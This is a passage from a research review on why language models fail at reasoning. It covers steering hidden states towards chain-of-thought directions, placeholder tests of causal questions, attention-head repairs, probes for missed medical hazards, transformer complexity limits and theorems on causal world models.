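This distinction matters most for the largest repair reported so far. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and film recommendations. They had each model answer a question with a chain of thought and saved its hidden state at every token. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly, and inserted the saved states one at a time at the end of this prompt. A state counted as "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise.

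For each question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed states (c⁻) and combined them into a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Finally, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same, and let the model answer. The table shows average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Tokens written by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
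| Direct answer, no change | 46% | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought, no change | 69% | 77% | 197 |
| Rotated towards c⁺ | 80% | 82% | 17 |
| Rotated towards d | 85% | 86% | 19 |
| Rotated towards c⁻ | 9% | 16% | 4 |
| Rotated towards the task's average direction | 46% | 50% | 8 |

The direction also corrected 64% of the questions that Llama had got wrong both when answering directly and when using a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that, for most questions, the model's hidden states can point in a direction that leads to the right answer in far fewer tokens than a chain of thought uses.

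Finding these directions required knowing the right answers. On a yes-or-no question, useless saved states might push the model towards "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. If the right answer is "yes", only the "yes" states count as recovering, so their average will push the model towards "yes" and it will answer correctly without having solved anything. On the tasks with two possible answers, 46% of Qwen's states were recovering, close to the half expected if the states were useless in this way. After rotation, Llama's accuracy on true-or-false logic problems rose from 58% to 100%, with about three tokens written per answer.

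Selection is a weaker explanation for problems with numerical answers, because a useless state would rarely produce the right number. On multi-step arithmetic, Llama wrote out short calculations and its accuracy rose from nearly zero to 82%, compared with 66% with chain of thought. Part of this gain probably came from overriding the direct prompt, which told the model not to show any steps. A single average direction for all the arithmetic problems also raised accuracy, to 48%, perhaps because it made the model write out its work.

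Across all 25 tasks, however, the average directions gave no gain, even on the questions used to build them. A program designed to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone also gave no gain. The experiment therefore shows that a direction leading to the right answer exists for most questions, but not that the model can find it. To test whether the directions carry the model's own knowledge, researchers could label the states by whether they produce a particular wrong answer. If the resulting directions led to that answer just as reliably, the information would be coming from the labels.

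### Variable names and causal questions

Language models sometimes fail when a problem's familiar names are replaced with symbols. *Vernier* (Yu, 2026) tested this on questions about cause and effect, such as whether an alarm is more likely to ring if a husband sets it. Yu replaced names such as "husband" and "alarm" with X₂ and X₃, leaving the probabilities and the right answer unchanged. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 54.5% on these questions, and from 84.5% to 50.5% on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning.

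Yu asked whether the model loses the information it needs when placeholders replace the names, or still has it but reads it out differently. Yu fine-tuned models on both the original and placeholder versions of each question and examined what changed inside them. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B scored 87% on the original questions and 89% on the placeholder versions. The training also reduced the gap on CRASS, a test the model had not trained on, from 34 points to about 25. Training only on the original wording slightly widened the gap on the main test.

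These gains alone do not show a readout failure. Accuracy on the original wording also rose by 24 points, so the training taught the model both to answer such questions and to cope with placeholders. The benefit was also uneven. On e-CARE, another test of everyday causes, the gap hardly changed in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Phi-3, the gap on the main test closed mostly because the model got worse at the original questions.

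The internal evidence is more specific but has a similar problem. A probe trained to identify the variable names in the original version was right 48% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states for the placeholder version before the training and 69.5% after it. The hidden states therefore still carried clues to the story's subject, but this doesn't show that the model could tell whether, for example, an alarm was more likely to ring.

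In another test, Yu took the hidden state from the end of the original question, about 80% of the way through the untrained network, and inserted it into the run with placeholders. The model then gave the same answer as on the original question 97% of the time, compared with 68.5% when the inserted state came from an unrelated question. This shows that the state largely determines the answer, but not that the run with placeholders already contained it, because the inserted state came from a run that had nearly finished computing the answer.

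Yu also tried to convert placeholder states into original ones with a single formula fitted on 500 questions. A simple shift in one direction had no effect, and more complicated linear formulas made the answers worse. As with the average directions of Mehrafarin and Konstas, a correction that works on one question did not generalize.

### Attention heads behind errors in longer chains

A repair that only switches off part of the model is less likely to supply the answer itself. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on seven tasks that can grow longer without requiring a new method, such as multiplication with more digits. One or two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the errors in each task. For example, when the model had to track the effects of 50 actions, 78.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

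The researchers compared cases where the network made such a mistake with similar cases where it was right. Largely the same late attention heads produced the next token in both. When the model was wrong, these heads usually ranked the wrong token above the right one, but the right one still ranked highly. The difference came from earlier heads. Switching off one of them raised the average probability of the right name by about 0.6, and the model then relied on nearly the same heads as when it had been right from the start.

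The method repairs answers as the model writes them, intervening only when the model is unusually uncertain about the next token. A small language model, trained on labelled errors, then picks three heads from a short list. The method switches off each head in turn and takes a majority vote on the token. The table shows average accuracy on the seven tasks, including for a version in which the researchers used the right answers to locate the errors.

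| Model | No repair | Automatic repair | Repair with error positions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |

The automatic repair is the better evidence for a readout failure, because it doesn't use the answer to the problem at test time. The small language model had learned from errors on only five of the seven tasks, but Qwen2.5 7B also gained four to five points on each of the other two. With only 100 problems per task, either gain could be due to chance. The average gain across all seven tasks is more reliable. Every model tested improved on average, though Qwen3 8B, which already scored 80.5%, gained only 1.6 points.

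The right token, such as a name, might rank highly simply because it appears in the problem. To check whether taking a different token was enough to fix the errors, the researchers discarded the model's top token and drew another. This helped only slightly on the 50-action problems and made multiplication much worse. Switching off the heads therefore did more than rule out the model's top token.

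The repair has limits that fit this explanation. Llama 3 8B solved none of the multiplication problems, even when the method was given the locations of the errors. The model may never have formed the right intermediate result, so the repair had no correct result to release. The short list may also have left out the heads responsible.

This kind of repair works only when most of the solution is correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a weaker model, about 28% accurate, whose written solutions rarely met that condition. Only 33% of its failures contained a false equation that a checker could find, and in about half of those the error was in the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. Telling the model what had gone wrong fixed 18.5% of its failures, compared with 15.1% when it simply tried again.

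### Medical warnings that interventions did not release

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, got a much less hopeful result with 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention or faced another hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B identified 65 of those 144 cases (45%), but a probe of its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model had nearly perfect knowledge that it did not express.

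The probe's score probably overstates how well the model's internals distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones. Doctors wrote half of the cases for the study, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the 200 real patient messages that made up the other half. A classifier that detected only which half a case came from would therefore score about 0.83. The two headline figures also measure different things, since a model can rank nearly every hazardous case above the harmless ones and still miss many if its threshold for giving a warning is high.

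The researchers then tried to correct the missed cases by changing the internals. They tested three methods on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model whose design routes its computation through named medical concepts:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
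| Strengthening hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's states at layer 22 towards those of recognised hazards | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Making a similar shift at layer 23, ten times as strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The changes to Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than random ones, so the answers they corrected are no evidence that the model was using those concepts. The strong shift in Qwen is more promising because it corrected far more answers than it made wrong. But at a tenth of that strength, it corrected five missed hazards, while a random direction corrected seven.

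These results show that an accurate probe does not guarantee a useful repair, but they are weaker evidence that repair is impossible. The method that strengthened hazard features was a particularly poor test of that. It relied on a tool trained on only these 400 cases, and the tool used about 1,455 features to describe each token when it was meant to use a few. All three methods also applied the same change to every case, although a missed drug interaction and a missed heart problem may need different corrections. The head-switching method of Li, Li and colleagues chose its change based on the context, but Basu and colleagues did not test a comparable method on Qwen.

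## What theory says about the limits

Only a proof can show that no model of a certain kind could succeed at a task, since experiments test particular models. The relevant theory covers what a transformer can compute, which rule its training leads it to, and what a system must have learned if it performs well when conditions change.

### What fits into a single pass

A dodecahedron has 12 identical faces, and 60 rotations leave it looking the same. Suppose a model reads a list of these rotations and has to name the final orientation. A person would combine them one at a time, which takes seven steps for eight rotations. A transformer can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then pair up the results, and so on, which takes three rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

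He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on an equivalent problem. Without a chain of thought, two-layer models could follow about 8 rotations, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler, accuracy fell from 100% to about 1.7%, the rate expected from guessing among 60 orientations.

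Behind this lies a general result. One pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class that computer scientists call TC⁰. A circuit of simple gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of thought adds when the input has n tokens:

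| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can solve | What stays out of reach if standard conjectures hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Following the dodecahedron; finding out whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| About log n tokens | Only problems that need very little memory (proportional to log n) | The one-way road problem |
| About n tokens | At least every task that updates one of a fixed number of states with each input | Problems that need much more than n² steps |
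| Any power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time | Everything harder |

One of the conjectures is that some problems like the dodecahedron one lie outside TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), and another is that the road problem takes more than logarithmic memory (L ≠ NL). Neither had been proved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote, but most complexity theorists accepted both. The positive results assume slightly idealised transformers and show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them.

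He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the rotation task written in words. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%. This is poor evidence for the theorem, because the models did just as badly with only four rotations and on a version where the order of the moves makes no difference. A model could solve that version in a single pass by adding up the moves, so something other than a limit on computation must have caused the failure.

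### Joining two facts in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it applies only to a single layer. In their example, the prompt lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. With only one layer, attention has to collect information from the list of professions before the network has identified John's mother.

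Each of the H attention heads can pass on d + 1 numbers of p bits from that list. A list of n people with n possible professions contains n log₂ n bits, so the layer must get some questions wrong whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

With 32 heads, d = 128 and p = 16, the left side is 66,048 bits, and a list exceeds that at about 5,300 people. For random lists of 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%.

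The proof applies to more than joining facts. Peng and colleagues note that it also covers a prompt that lists birthplaces and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to come from the last token. In a single layer, the model has to gather birthplaces at the question mark before any information about Einstein has reached that token. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the bound to one layer of a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, so the bottleneck is not unique to attention.

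Real models have dozens of layers. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for any fixed number of layers, L, again without a conjecture, for a composition task that grows with L. The limit applies when

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the size of the input. With the same 32 heads, two layers are guaranteed to fail only once n reaches 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, a number with more than 1,200 digits. For inputs of realistic size, the evidence that deeper models cannot do such tasks has to come from experiments.

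### Which assumptions still stand

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 by finding faster algorithms. Aaronson (2026) puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly e^(n/√log n) for n variables, which grows more slowly than any true exponential. The strong form of the hypothesis is also false.

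Any theorem about transformers that assumed either hypothesis therefore needs a new proof, though its conclusion may still be true. The refutation does not settle whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹ or L from NL, so it does not weaken the results of Merrill and Sabharwal. The practical effect is also small. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer.

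The remaining limits explain only some reasoning failures. A two-hop question needs two dependent steps, and even fairly small language models have more than 20 layers, so failures on these questions must have another cause, such as facts that the later layers cannot look up. The limits matter more for long calculations that a model must do without writing out the steps. More training data can't remove them, and extra layers only let the model do somewhat longer calculations before it reaches them. They don't apply to a model that writes out its steps, so they cannot account for the collapse on long puzzles, where the models wrote down every move.

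### Rules that the data cannot tell apart

A network may be able to represent the right rule and still learn another. Suppose every training question has the form "Tom is taller than Ann. Ann is taller than Bob. Who is tallest?", with the tallest person always mentioned first. Two rules then answer every training question correctly:

| Question | Name whoever comes first | Name the person nobody is taller than |
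|---|---|---|
| Training: Tom is taller than Ann, Ann than Bob | Tom | Tom |
| Training: Eve is taller than Max, Max than Lea | Eve | Eve |
| New: Ann is taller than Bob, Tom than Ann | Ann | Tom |

A million more questions in the training order would fit both rules equally well. The new question alone rules out the shortcut.

A very simple network shows why gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can settle on the shortcut. For each person, let g be 1 if nobody is taller and −1 otherwise, and let s be 3 if the person comes first and −3 otherwise. The signal for position is stronger here because a network can read position directly from the text, while g takes a comparison. The network gives each person the score

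a·s + b·g

and training tries to make this 1 for the right answer and −1 for everyone else. In the training questions s always equals 3g, so any weights with 3a + b = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal. If both weights start at zero, a grows three times as fast as b, and training stops at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. On the new question Ann then scores 0.8 and Tom −0.8, so the network answers "Ann". More questions of the old kind would not move the weights, because the error on them is already zero.

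If the new question is in the training data, Tom has to score 1, which requires −3a + b = 1. Together with 3a + b = 1, this gives a = 0 and b = 1, which is the general rule. One question of the right kind is therefore enough to determine the rule. Learning it may still take very long if that question is one in a million, because it contributes little to each update. A large network could also memorise that question as an exception and keep the shortcut for everything else.

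The shortcut dominates in this example only because its signal is stronger. If the strengths were reversed, the same procedure would have learned mostly the general rule. When several rules fit the data, the network's design and starting point determine which one it learns.

Training can also fail to find a rule that the data does determine. Some of the transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* were trained to write down the orientation only after every few rotations, and they never did better than guessing. Yet four-layer models could combine about 30 rotations in a single pass when training supplied the right orientation at every position. The network should therefore have been able to combine just a few, so training was probably the obstacle.

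### Cause and effect in ordinary data

Data can also fail to show which of two things causes the other. Suppose that out of 100 days, 20 have rain and wet streets, 5 have wet streets without rain, and 75 have neither. A model in which rain wets the streets can reproduce these numbers exactly, and so can one in which wet streets bring rain. Their predictions differ for days when someone hoses the streets. The first predicts rain on 20% of those days, and the second predicts it on 80%, because it rained on 20 of the 25 days with wet streets. No number of ordinary days would show which model is right without some hosed days, though a modest number of those would be enough.

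Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs well under enough changes to the world, such as fixing a variable at one value, must have learned the causal structure. In their setting, the agent knows which change, or shift, has taken place. It receives some information, makes a decision and gets a score that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its regret, δ, is how far its average score falls short of the best possible one.

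If the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift of this kind and every random mixture of these shifts, an observer can work out an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers everything that affects the score. It is exact if δ is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose it chooses between boots and shoes, and boots score one point more than shoes on a wet street and one point less on a dry one. An observer wants to find p, the chance that rain wets the street. The observer arranges for rain with probability q and for a dry street otherwise, and tells the agent the value of q. The advantage of boots is then

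q(2p − 1) − (1 − q) = 2pq − 1

A perfect agent switches to boots when this rises above zero, at q = 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. The observer then repeats the procedure with rain ruled out. If the chance of a wet street changes, rain affects the street. Similar tests on the other variables reveal the rest of the causal structure.

The theorem applies only if the agent does well under shifts to every relevant variable and its decision does not change the variables that determine its score. No single decision can be best in all circumstances, because an agent that always made it would succeed without knowing anything about the world. The theorem also excludes rare environments in which effects cancel out exactly. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model. The rewording experiments changed far less than the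 theorem requires, so good results on them would not guarantee a full causal model.

### Agents with many goals

A successor, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deals with agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Here a world model is a list of probabilities, one for each chance P that a given action leads from one state to another. The agent must handle goals with up to n successive parts and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine each probability to within

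√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an event has probability P = 0.5 and an agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.1). The agent's estimate of P could be off by as much as 0.75 if its goals have two parts, which is too loose a limit to be useful, but only by about 0.07 if they have 101 parts. With 1,001-part goals, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a model accurate to about 0.07. But a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events. For P = 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and 101-part goals, the possible error is nearly five times P.

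In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have to choose, before it starts, whether to aim to get through a sticking door on more than 60 of 100 tries or on at most 60. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, so its choice shows whether its chance of getting through on each try is above or below roughly 60%. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows the estimate, and more tries allow finer distinctions, so the error shrinks as n grows.

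Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. This fits the orbit study, in which a transformer predicted planets' positions well without having learned the law of gravity. Its training did not require it to handle altered forces or plan several steps ahead. Adapting to a changed environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent can meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem without learning the causal relations among variables that change at the same time.

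### Why failing a test does not prove that a model is missing

Both theorems show that an agent that performs reliably has learned a model. An agent without an accurate model must therefore do badly somewhere. But poor performance does not prove that an agent lacks an accurate model, because the agent may have one and plan poorly with it.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about its model. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

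The theorems prove that an observer could calculate such a model from the agent's behaviour. This is different from finding a pattern in the hidden states that drives the answer, because it does not show where the model is or whether the agent uses it. The theorems are also hard to apply to language models, whose performance varies so much from task to task. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the single guarantee with separate ones for individual transitions between states. If an agent is reliable on goals involving one transition, it must have an accurate model of that transition, even if it fails elsewhere.
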